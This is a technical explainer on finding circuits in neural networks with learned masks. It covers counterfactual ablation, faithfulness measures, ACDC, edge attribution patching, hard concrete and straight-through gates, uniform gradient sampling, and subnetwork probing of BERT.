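# Learned masks for finding circuits in neural networks

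## What a learned mask searches for

A learned mask is a tool for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher attaches a number, called a gate, to every candidate part of the network. A gate of 1 leaves its part on, and a gate of 0 removes it. The full set of gates is the mask. An optimizer adjusts the gates, with the network's weights frozen, to keep as few parts on as possible while preserving the behaviour. The parts left on form a circuit, a small piece of the network that is enough on its own to produce the behaviour.

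Learning masks to find circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. The training technique comes from pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Circuit researchers instead want to know which parts of a network produce one behaviour and how those parts connect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that their methods generally make the network slower to run.

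### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Finally, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

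Circuits depend on how these components connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. A component's input therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each earlier component, including those many layers back, and a researcher can alter one contribution without changing the others.

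A toy network shows the bookkeeping. It has an embedding, one attention head, one MLP and an output. Write $e$, $a$ and $m$ for what the first three add to the stream. Then

$$a = f_{\text{head}}(e), \qquad m = f_{\text{MLP}}(e + a), \qquad \text{scores} = f_{\text{out}}(e + a + m).$$

The four components are the nodes of the network's computational graph. Each term inside a bracket is an edge, the path by which one node's output enters another node's input. The six edges are embedding to head, embedding to MLP, embedding to output, head to MLP, head to output, and MLP to output. Each edge can be on or off, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible circuits, few enough for a computer to try them all.

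This is impossible in real models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is the field's standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads and about 32,000 edges at the usual level of detail. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied learned masks to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. The number of possible circuits in that model has more than a million digits.

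### One prompt and its counterfactual

Evaluating a circuit requires a behaviour to test it against. The most common choice is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task. Wang and colleagues worked out by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on it. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because a single-token answer is easy to score.

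A token's logit is the raw score the model gives it. The *logit difference* on this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a positive value means the model scores the right name higher. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Removing a part is called *ablation*, and the obvious way to do it is to set the part's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Zeroing also destroys everything the part carries, including facts that have little to do with the question, such as that the text is English. Many researchers therefore use a *counterfactual input*, a minimally changed prompt with a different correct answer. Here it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave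 a drink to", where the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on this second prompt, stores every component's output (call them $\tilde e$, $\tilde a$ and $\tilde m$), and substitutes a stored output wherever an edge is off. In the toy network, removing the edge from head to MLP gives

$$m = f_{\text{MLP}}(e + \tilde a),$$

while the output node goes on receiving the real $a$. The two prompts share their setting, grammar and names. They differ only in who gives the drink, and so the ablation takes out only that.

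Which components a search finds depends on the counterfactual. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several counterfactuals for IOI. Exchanging the roles of the two names, as above, traces where the model keeps the value and position of the indirect object. Replacing all the names with new ones, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, picks up a wider range of components, so it suits a search for every component involved.

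With all six edges off, the toy network's output node receives $\tilde e + \tilde a + \tilde m$, and the network outputs "John" exactly as if it had been given the other prompt. If the edge from embedding to head is off, the head computes $\tilde a$, so the two edges leaving it carry the counterfactual value whether their gates are open or shut. Once such dead edges are set aside, only 16 of the 64 masks can differ in their effect. A search that penalizes open edges should shut the dead ones, since they add to the penalty without changing the output.

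*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. There are several ways to put a number on it. The hand-made circuit of Wang and colleagues came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. (They ablated with average outputs over prompts containing three unrelated names.) Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

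$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})},$$

where $m(\cdot)$ now stands for the logit difference. Suppose that the full model scores 3.5 on the Mary prompt and the empty circuit, which behaves as if it had the John prompt, scores −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the names then has a faithfulness of 0.5, which sounds better than it is.

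The other common measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares whole probability distributions. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the circuit gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model and the circuit assign the same probability to every token, and positive otherwise. If the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit is split evenly between "Mary" and "John", the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. A component might raise the logits of both names equally because a name should come next. Removing it wouldn't change the logit difference, but it would change the output distribution and therefore the KL divergence.

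### The optimization problem

The search can now be stated exactly. Let $G$ be the set of all edges in the model, $C$ the edges in the circuit, $x$ a prompt and $\tilde x$ its counterfactual. Bhaskar and colleagues look for

$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x,\tilde x)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge s.$$

Here $p_G$ and $p_C$ are the next-token predictions of the full model and of the circuit, and $D$ is a distance between them, usually the KL divergence. The average is over the prompt pairs that define the task. The constraint requires the *sparsity*, the share of candidate parts that the mask removes, to be at least $s$. Without it the problem would be trivial, since a mask that removes nothing matches the full model perfectly.

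In the toy network a target of $s = 0.5$ allows at most three edges. That leaves 42 masks, and one could run each of them and take the best. For larger models it helps to write the gates into the network. Give the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ a gate $z_{ji}$, and the toy MLP becomes

$$m = f_{\text{MLP}}\big(z_{em}\,e + (1 - z_{em})\,\tilde e + z_{am}\,a + (1 - z_{am})\,\tilde a\big).$$

When every gate is 0 or 1, this is the same ablation as before. But the circuit's output is now a function of the gates that is also defined for values in between, where an edge carries a blend of the real and the counterfactual contribution. This lets gradient descent, which also trains the networks themselves, optimize the mask.

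A circuit is best only relative to the chosen prompts, counterfactuals, distance and target. Changing any of these may change which circuit is best.

### Testing edges one at a time, or all together

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy search that starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. In the toy network, it would first ablate the edge from the MLP to the output and measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the full model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. It then tests the next edge into the output, keeping earlier removals in place, and after that the edges into the MLP and the head. Because each edge needs its own test, the toy network requires six tests and a model with millions of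 edges requires millions.

*Edge attribution patching* avoids the separate tests by estimating all their results at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the prompt and once on the counterfactual, then make a single backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. Let $u$ be what an edge carries on the real prompt, $\tilde u$ what it carries on the counterfactual, and $L$ the logit difference. The edge's score is

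$$(\tilde u - u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u},$$

the size of the swap multiplied by the rate at which $L$ responds to small changes. The method ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$. The KL divergence cannot take the place of $L$ here. Before any ablation it stands at zero, its minimum, where every gradient vanishes. And the score is a straight-line guess at a curved function: on a task about completing Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation with the measured effects of ablation (R² = 0.27).

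Judging edges one at a time can be misleading because the importance of one edge can depend on which others are present. Suppose the toy network's head can produce "Mary" either by adding to the output directly or by passing information through the MLP, and that either route is enough. The direct route takes two edges (embedding to head, head to output) and the longer route takes three. If ACDC tests the edge from MLP to output first, it removes that edge and ends with the direct route. If it tests the edge from head to output first, it removes that one instead and is left with the longer route, because it never revisits an earlier decision. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing change the result in one of their experiments.

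Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a small network to isolate such cases. Two heads feed one later unit, and the unit combines them as a logical AND, as a logical OR or as a plain sum. These are the unit's outputs:

| Heads left on | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| first only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
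| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution patching, ACDC and Edge Pruning (the learned-mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues) all found both heads in the AND and sum networks. Attribution patching found neither head in the OR network, because it scores each head while the other is fully on, and small changes to the scored head then don't affect the output. ACDC and Edge Pruning each kept one head in that network.

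Training all the gates together gets past the flat spot because each gradient is taken at the current state of the whole mask. In the OR network, the unit's output stays at 1 as long as the two gates add up to at least 1. The sparsity penalty can lower both gates without changing the output until their sum falls below 1. The output then drops, and the gradient of the loss counteracts the penalty. A gate that has begun to close can also reopen as others close, which cannot happen in ACDC. In the toy network, the optimizer may therefore replace the detour with the direct route, which has a lower sparsity penalty.

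Joint training does not guarantee a good mask, though. Gradient descent can settle on a poor one, and the mask method that weighs many edges at once did not score highest on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Joint training does not solve the problem of redundancy either. Which of the two OR heads Edge Pruning kept depended on the starting values of the gates, and the sparsity target favoured discarding the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but not *complete*, because it lacks parts that do the task in the full model, and removing the circuit from the model would not remove the behaviour. Real models also have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output in IOI, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

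### The steps of a run

In practice, a user of learned masks goes through roughly these steps.

1. Choose a behaviour and write prompt pairs for it. Check that the model can do the task at all: GPT-2 small gets 6% on the multiple-choice questions in MIB, so a circuit for them would explain very little.
2. Set some pairs aside. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their IOI masks on 200 examples and tested them on 36,084 others, where earlier work had scored circuits on the same examples used to find them.
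3. Decide what gets a gate (whole heads and MLPs, the edges between them, or something finer) and what replaces a removed part.
4. Freeze the model's weights, attach the gates, and pick a loss and a target sparsity.
5. Train the gates. For GPT-2 small Bhaskar and colleagues took 3,000 steps and raised the target gradually over the first 2,500.
6. Round every gate to 0 or 1. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 will do, or one chosen so that the share of gates left on equals the average gate value before rounding.
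7. Run the rounded circuit on the held-out pairs and measure its faithfulness, then repeat the training from other random starting points to see how much of the circuit comes back.

The search produces a list of edges or components. Working out what each one does is a separate task, which can be harder than the search when a thousand edges remain.

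## Making an on-or-off choice trainable

Gradient descent improves a parameter in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. It cannot train an on-or-off gate this way. Suppose a gate $z$ is 1 when its parameter $\theta$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving $\theta$ from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the gate open and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except at $\theta = 0$, where the gate jumps and the gradient is undefined.

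The simplest remedy is to train a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1, with a penalty proportional to that value. These plain gates tend to stop partway. Take a part that the network needs, and suppose the loss is 0 with its gate open, 1 with it shut, and $(1-z)^2$ in between. With a penalty of $0.4z$, the total is

$$(1-z)^2 + 0.4z.$$

This equals 0.40 for an open gate ($z = 1$) and 1 for a shut gate ($z = 0$), but its minimum is 0.36, at $z = 0.8$. Gradient descent settles at 0.8, although a gate in a circuit must be either 0 or 1, and $z = 1$ is the better of those two settings.

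Real masks have the same problem. When every gate is open, the KL divergence has no gradient to offset a penalty on gate size, so the penalty pushes all the gates below 1, including those of parts that matter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes such gates as stuck in local minima, where each has the best magnitude for its part but none is fully open or closed. Gates in that state don't define a circuit, and rounding them can change what the network does.

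### Training a probability instead

One way round this is to make each gate a coin toss that comes up open with probability $p$, and to train $p$. In the example, the expected total is

$$0.4\,p + 1\cdot(1-p) = 1 - 0.6\,p.$$

The expected loss is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is at one end, here $p = 1$. With many gates, it is still a straight line in each probability when the others are fixed, so an intermediate probability can give the same loss as the two ends but never a lower loss than both. The expected loss also changes smoothly with $p$, even though each toss gives 0 or 1.

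Apart from the penalty, the slope of that line is the loss with the part on minus the loss with it off, averaged over the states of the other gates. Measuring this directly takes two runs per gate, which is slow for the same reason as ACDC's one-by-one tests. A faster method is to set all the gates at random, run the network once and use the resulting loss for every gate, multiplied by $1/p$ if the gate was open and by $-1/(1-p)$ if it was shut. This estimate is right on average (unbiased) but extremely noisy. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5, the loss is around 2, and removing the part changes it by 0.01. Each run then gives an estimate near +4 or −4, and the typical error falls to 0.01 only after averaging about 160,000 runs. Li and Janson got poor estimates this way because most of the variation came from which *other* edges happened to be open.

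This kind of noise is an old problem for networks with random on-or-off units. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) derives an unbiased but high-variance gradient estimator for these units and proposes training a second predictor to approximate it. Circuit researchers instead get gradients from an ordinary backward pass, which requires the gate to respond to small changes in its parameter at least some of the time.

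### The hard concrete gate

The most common solution comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, who wanted to prune networks while training them. Their gate is random, returns exactly 0 or exactly 1 in a good share of draws, and takes intermediate values in the rest. Write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each draw has four steps:

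$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \theta}{\tau}\right)$$

$$\bar s = 1.2\,s - 0.1$$

$$z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$$

The second line turns the uniform draw into noise centred on zero, adds the trainable parameter $\theta$, and divides the sum by a temperature $\tau$. The third stretches the result from the interval (0, 1) to the interval (−0.1, 1.1). The last line sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Without the stretch, the gate could come close to 0 but never reach it. The gate $z$ follows the *hard concrete distribution*, and the unstretched $s$ follows the binary concrete distribution.

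Louizos and colleagues set $\tau = 2/3$. With that temperature and $\theta = 0$, four draws turn out like this:

| $u$ | $s$ | stretched | gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

Once $u$ is fixed, $z$ is a function of $\theta$ that the backward pass can differentiate. The derivative is $1.2\,s(1-s)/\tau$ when the gate is strictly between 0 and 1, and zero when it is clamped. Only the intermediate draws therefore pass a gradient from the task loss to $\theta$, so they must be common enough for training to work.

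How common they are follows from the formula. The gate is 0 when $s$ is at most 1/12, because $1.2 \times 1/12 = 0.1$. The sigmoid is at most 1/12 when its input is at most $-\log 11$, so the noise must be at most $-\theta - \tau\log 11$. The noise $\log u - \log(1-u)$ lies below a value $x$ exactly when $u$ lies below $\sigma(x)$, which happens with probability $\sigma(x)$. Therefore

$$P(z=0) = \sigma(-\theta - \tau\log 11), \qquad P(z=1) = \sigma(\theta - \tau\log 11),$$

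where the second formula comes from the same steps at the upper end. With $\tau = 2/3$, the term $\tau\log 11$ is about 1.60. This gives:

| $\theta$ | exactly 0 | in between | exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

An undecided gate therefore receives a gradient on most draws. A gate with $\theta = 3$ is nearly always open, but about one draw in five still passes back a gradient. Without the noise, this gate would stay clamped at 1 and never change. Lowering the temperature makes more draws exactly 0 or 1. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0$, 88% of draws are exactly 0 or 1, and only the other 12% pass back a gradient.

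The same calculation yields the penalty. The L0 norm of a list of numbers is the count of its non-zero entries, and a count has no useful gradient. But the *expected* count is a sum of probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0 = \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0) = \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i + \tau\log 11).$$

This is the *L0 penalty*. It is smooth in every $\theta_i$ and can be computed without sampling. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the task loss.

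The penalty is the same for a gate of 0.8 as for a gate of 1, since both are non-zero. Partly closing a gate therefore no longer reduces the penalty, as it did for the plain gate. In the one-gate example, a value of 0.8 now gives an error of 0.04 plus a penalty of 0.40, and the total of 0.44 is worse than the 0.40 of a fully open gate. Training can still favor an intermediate value if the network does better with a part at half strength than with the part fully on or off, because the random gate sometimes takes those values.

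Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied the method to interpretability in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They attached hard concrete gates to the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, froze those weights, and trained the gates and a small output layer to find subnetworks that perform linguistic tasks. Like Louizos and colleagues, they drew one set of gates per gradient step, which saves compute but makes each gradient noisier.

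Papers differ in how they apply the temperature. Louizos and colleagues and Cao and colleagues divide the sum of the noise and the parameter by it, and all the probabilities above follow that convention. The formula Bhaskar and colleagues printed for Edge Pruning multiplies only the noise by 2/3. Taken literally, that makes a gate with $\theta = 0$ exactly 0 in only 3% of draws and exactly 1 in another 3%. A parameter value or penalty formula from one version would therefore mean something different in the other.

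After training, the noise has to go. Louizos and colleagues replace each random gate with the fixed value

$$\hat z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,\sigma(\theta) - 0.1)\big),$$

which drops the temperature too. It is still a fraction whenever $\theta$ lies between about −2.4 and 2.4. That is acceptable in a pruned classifier, but a circuit needs a yes or no for each part, so circuit searches add a final threshold.

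### Rounding forwards, ignoring the rounding backwards

Another approach, the *straight-through estimator*, runs the network with strictly binary gates but computes the gradient as if they had not been rounded. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimator clearly biased.

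Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, use it in DiscoGP, a method that masks a model's weights and edges together. Each gate starts from a *Gumbel-sigmoid* score:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right), \qquad U_1, U_2 \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

The noise looks different from that of the hard concrete gate, but it has the same distribution. (It is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution, hence the name.) So $s$ is again the unstretched binary concrete variable. DiscoGP then rounds it:

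$$z = \big[\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{detach}} + s.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5)$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s$ cancel, so $z$ is exactly 0 or 1. The backward pass treats the bracket marked "detach" as a constant, so $z$ has the same derivative as $s$.

At any temperature, a score exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\theta$ is larger than the noise, so each gate in the forward pass is fully on with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and fully off otherwise. DiscoGP's sparsity loss adds the average of $\sigma(\theta)$ over the weight gates to the average over the edge gates, which gives the expected share of weights that are on plus the expected share of edges that are on. A gate with $\theta = 0$ counts as 0.5 in its average. A hard concrete gate with $\theta = 0$ counts as 0.83 in the L0 penalty, because draws between 0 and 1 count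 in full. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the same masks and sparsity term to audio models.

The estimator is biased because an on-or-off choice depends on the difference between the loss at 1 and the loss at 0, but the backward pass supplies the slope at whichever value the gate took. In the one-gate example, the loss $(1-z)^2$ has slope 0 at an open gate and −2 at a shut one, while the true difference is −1. If the estimator passes these slopes directly to $p$, they average to $-2(1-p)$. Adding the penalty's 0.4 gives zero at $p = 0.8$, so training stalls at the same value as it did with the plain gate. DiscoGP weights the slopes by the derivative of the noisy sigmoid, which changes the size of the error, but it also evaluates them only at 0 and 1.

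How much harm this bias does depends on the network. According to the 2013 paper on conditional computation, the straight-through estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, but this is not guaranteed through several layers. *MuProp* (2015) proposes an unbiased alternative. It finds that straight-through training has low variance and works well in practice, but that the unbiased method does significantly better on certain tasks.

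The name "straight-through estimator" covers more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for a crude substitution that sets the derivative of the step to 1, while others use it for an estimator derived for random binary units, which approximates the difference between the two outcomes by a straight line. The two are related, because replacing the step's derivative with the slope of a sigmoid amounts to assuming a particular kind of noise on the parameter. For the ordinary sigmoid, this is the noise that DiscoGP adds explicitly.

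### Sharpening a sigmoid

Randomness is not essential. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, use a deterministic gate, $z = \sigma(\beta\theta)$, and make it steeper as training proceeds. At $\beta = 1$ this is a plain soft gate. As $\beta$ grows, the sigmoid approaches the step function, and a penalty on the sum of the gates approaches a count of the open ones. The schedule is exponential,

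$$\beta_t = \beta_T^{\,t/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $\beta_T$ the final steepness. With $\beta_T = 200$, a gate whose parameter stays at 0.1 develops as follows:

| Point in training | $\beta$ | gate | derivative with respect to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| halfway | 14 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| end | 200 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The derivative first rises and then vanishes, after which the gate can no longer change. A larger $\beta_T$ makes this happen earlier. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final value of about 150 or 200, and reset $\beta$ to 1 for any further round of pruning.

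At first, this method also favors a gate value of 0.8, as the plain gate does. But as $\beta$ rises, a smaller and smaller positive $\theta$ is enough to hold the gate at 0.8, and in the end the sign of $\theta$ alone decides whether the gate is open or shut. Even a gate that receives no gradient ends up open or shut, depending on where it started. This probably explains why, in Savarese and colleagues' experiments, moving the starting value of $\theta$ between −0.3 and 0.3 largely determined how many weights survived, while changing the penalty's strength had little effect.

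A sigmoid never equals exactly 0, though at high $\beta$ the computer's limited precision rounds the smallest gates to 0. To guarantee that the mask is binary, Savarese and colleagues apply the step function to $\theta$ after training.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson go back to the coin-toss objective and look for a better estimate of its slope. They need the loss with a part on minus the loss with it off, for every part at once. Their method, *uniform gradient sampling*, relies on a basic fact of calculus: the average slope along a path from 0 to 1 equals the total change between its ends. If a gate's value is uniform on that interval and the other gates stay fixed, then

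$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right] = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,dz = L(z=1) - L(z=0).$$

One backward pass at a random partial value thus gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of removing the part completely. In the one-gate example, the slope $-2(1-z)$ averages to −1, the correct difference. Adding the penalty gives −0.6 at every value of $p$, so the gate opens fully.

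In practice each gate has a parameter $\theta$ and a retention probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. For every run of the network, the method draws the gate by this rule, with $w = p(1-p)$:

- a uniform value between 0 and 1, with probability $w$
- exactly 1, with probability $p - w/2$
- exactly 0, with probability $1 - p - w/2$

For a retention probability $p$ of 0.9, $w$ is 0.09. The gate takes a partial value in 9% of draws, equals 1 in 85.5%, and equals 0 in 5.5%. Half of the partial draws would otherwise have been 1 and half would have been 0, so the gate's average value is still $p$.

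Only the partial draws contribute to the gradient of the task loss. For gate $k$ the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial p_k} + \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j:\,0<z_k^{(j)}<1}\frac{\partial L^{(j)}}{\partial z_k^{(j)}},$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty, $j$ runs over the examples in the batch, and $N_k$ is the number of examples in which gate $k$ took a partial value. The optimizer passes this through the sigmoid to update $\theta$. Li and Janson typically used batches of 60, made up of five prompts with twelve independent sets of gates each. A gate at $p = 0.9$ then has five or six partial draws per batch. At $p = 0.99$ it has none in more than half of the batches, and in those the task loss leaves it alone.

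A larger $w$ gives a gate more partial draws. This makes the gate's own estimate less noisy but disturbs the estimates for all the other gates, which should be computed with that gate at 0 or 1. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and Janson show that the best $w$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times a factor for how noisy the gate's gradient is. They tried including the noise factor, but it did not help. The $p(1-p)$ term concentrates the partial draws on undecided gates.

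Because many gates take partial values in the same run, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. It would be unbiased if the effect of removing one part changed linearly with the value of every other gate, but this isn't true of real networks. The interference between gates is largest at the start of training. Li and Janson start every gate at $\theta = 1$, or $p \approx 0.73$, where $w$ is about 0.20. In GPT-2 small, about 6,400 edges then have partial values in a typical run. The number falls as the gates move towards 0 or 1.

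### Bias, variance and exact zeros

Bias here means error in estimating the slope of the coin-toss objective, the one whose gates are only ever on or off.

| Method | Bias | Variance from sampling | Exact zeros during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting the whole loss by each toss | none | very high | yes |
| Hard concrete | some, because partial gates are part of its objective | yes, usually one draw per step | yes, in some draws |
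| Gumbel-sigmoid, straight-through | yes, from slopes taken at the ends | low | yes, in every closed gate |
| Continuous sparsification | yes, especially while $\beta$ is small | none | only through limited precision |
| Uniform gradient sampling | none for one gate, some for many | yes, averaged over the partial draws | yes, in most closed gates |

The hard concrete gate's gradient is an unbiased estimate only for its own objective, the average loss over hard concrete draws. Louizos and colleagues present that objective as a close stand-in for the on-or-off one. Li and Janson attribute the method's success less to the L0 argument than to its use of gradients at scattered partial values, which roughly approximates the average slope between 0 and 1. The approximation is rough because hard concrete draws do not spread evenly over the interval.

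Savarese and colleagues argue against random gates. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and measured how many of its weights each method could remove while keeping accuracy within two percentage points of the original. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4% and the hard concrete method removed 13.6%. Part of the problem was the switch from random gates to fixed ones. With the noise-free gates that Louizos and colleagues recommend, accuracy fell to chance once more than 90% of the weights were gone. Sampling several masks and keeping the best one helped greatly, but the hard concrete method still performed worse than its rivals.

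That result applies only partly to circuits. Savarese and colleagues trained the weights along with the mask, so drawing a new random mask at each step also disrupted how the weights learned. This can't happen in a circuit search, where the weights are frozen. They also put a gate on every weight. Louizos and colleagues instead gated whole neurons, and with milder pruning their image classifiers did slightly better than the same networks trained with dropout, a standard method that switches off units at random.

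Li and Janson compared hard concrete gates with their own method, uniform gradient sampling, on frozen GPT-2 small. Their method found better circuits in their tests. After 10,000 batches, many of the hard concrete parameters were still near zero, where a gate is neither clearly on nor clearly off. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a handful were far from zero, so the exact cut-off used to read out the circuit made little difference.

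## Masking whole components and neurons

A gate can turn a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or an entire layer on or off. This choice determines how many gates to train and what one can conclude from the finished mask. Some of the first masks on frozen language models came out of a dispute about probes, a simpler tool.

### Subnetwork probing

A *probe* tests whether a trained model represents some property of its input. For example, to test whether BERT represents parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through the frozen model and trains a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the vector BERT computes for it. High accuracy suggests that the vector contains this information, but the classifier may instead have learned the task from its thousands of labelled training sentences. A weaker classifier is less able to do this, but a linear one misses anything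 the model encodes nonlinearly.

Cao and colleagues designed *subnetwork probing* to take parts away from a model instead of adding them. It uses the masked BERT described earlier, in which a closed gate sets its weights to zero. The only new piece is the classification head, a small output layer that trains along with the gates. For part-of-speech tagging, the head is a linear layer from BERT's output to the tags. The sparsity penalty stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half, and then holds its final value.

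The encoder amounts to 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, and a gate can cover any rectangular block within a matrix. Cao and colleagues tried nine block sizes. One gate per matrix gives 72 gates, one per column (a neuron) gives 55,296, and one per weight gives about 42 million. They use one gate per neuron by default.

They compared the mask with an ordinary MLP probe and with fine-tuning, which retrains all of BERT's weights. They also ran each method on two randomized copies of BERT. The first has random encoder weights but keeps the word embeddings, while the second has random embeddings too. The randomized parts hold no knowledge from pretraining, so a good probe should do badly on these copies.

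| Task | State of BERT | Mask | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | all reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | all reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entity recognition | pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
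| | encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | all reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On pretrained BERT, the mask scores higher than the MLP probe in all three tasks, by ten points in parsing, although the MLP has about 1.2 million trainable weights. Parsing (working out which word depends on which) relies on context, and resetting the encoder lowers the mask's score by 32.55 points. Fine-tuning the same reset encoder reaches 79.10. The training data were therefore enough to learn a good deal of parsing, but the mask and its head could not learn it. Tagging is a weaker test because most words have one usual part of speech and the embeddings, which were not reset, still identify the word.

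The comparison between the mask and the MLP on reset models is more mixed than Cao and colleagues suggest. They describe the mask as much less accurate there for parsing and entity recognition, but the two probes are nearly level in parsing when only the encoder is reset. In tagging, the mask scores slightly higher than the MLP on both reset models. The only large gap is in entity recognition with everything reset. Raising the penalty to 25 times its default strength widens that gap by lowering the mask's score to 3.41, but it also lowers the mask's score on pretrained BERT to 72.26.

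To compare probes of equal complexity, Cao and colleagues counted the bits needed to write each one down. Each gate in the mask takes one bit. For the MLP, they plotted a range from 1 to 32 bits per weight, and they shrank the probe by restricting the rank of its hidden layer. The mask was more accurate at every budget. In tagging and parsing, it did well even with 72 bits, one for each matrix, while the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at about 20,000 bits. The count leaves out the classification head, which has thousands of trained numbers in both probes, so training supplied more than 72 bits.

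A mask also shows where the surviving weights are. Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while maintaining accuracy, then counted the surviving weights in each layer. In pretrained BERT, the weights for parsing were in higher layers than those for tagging, and the weights for entity recognition were higher still. In the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

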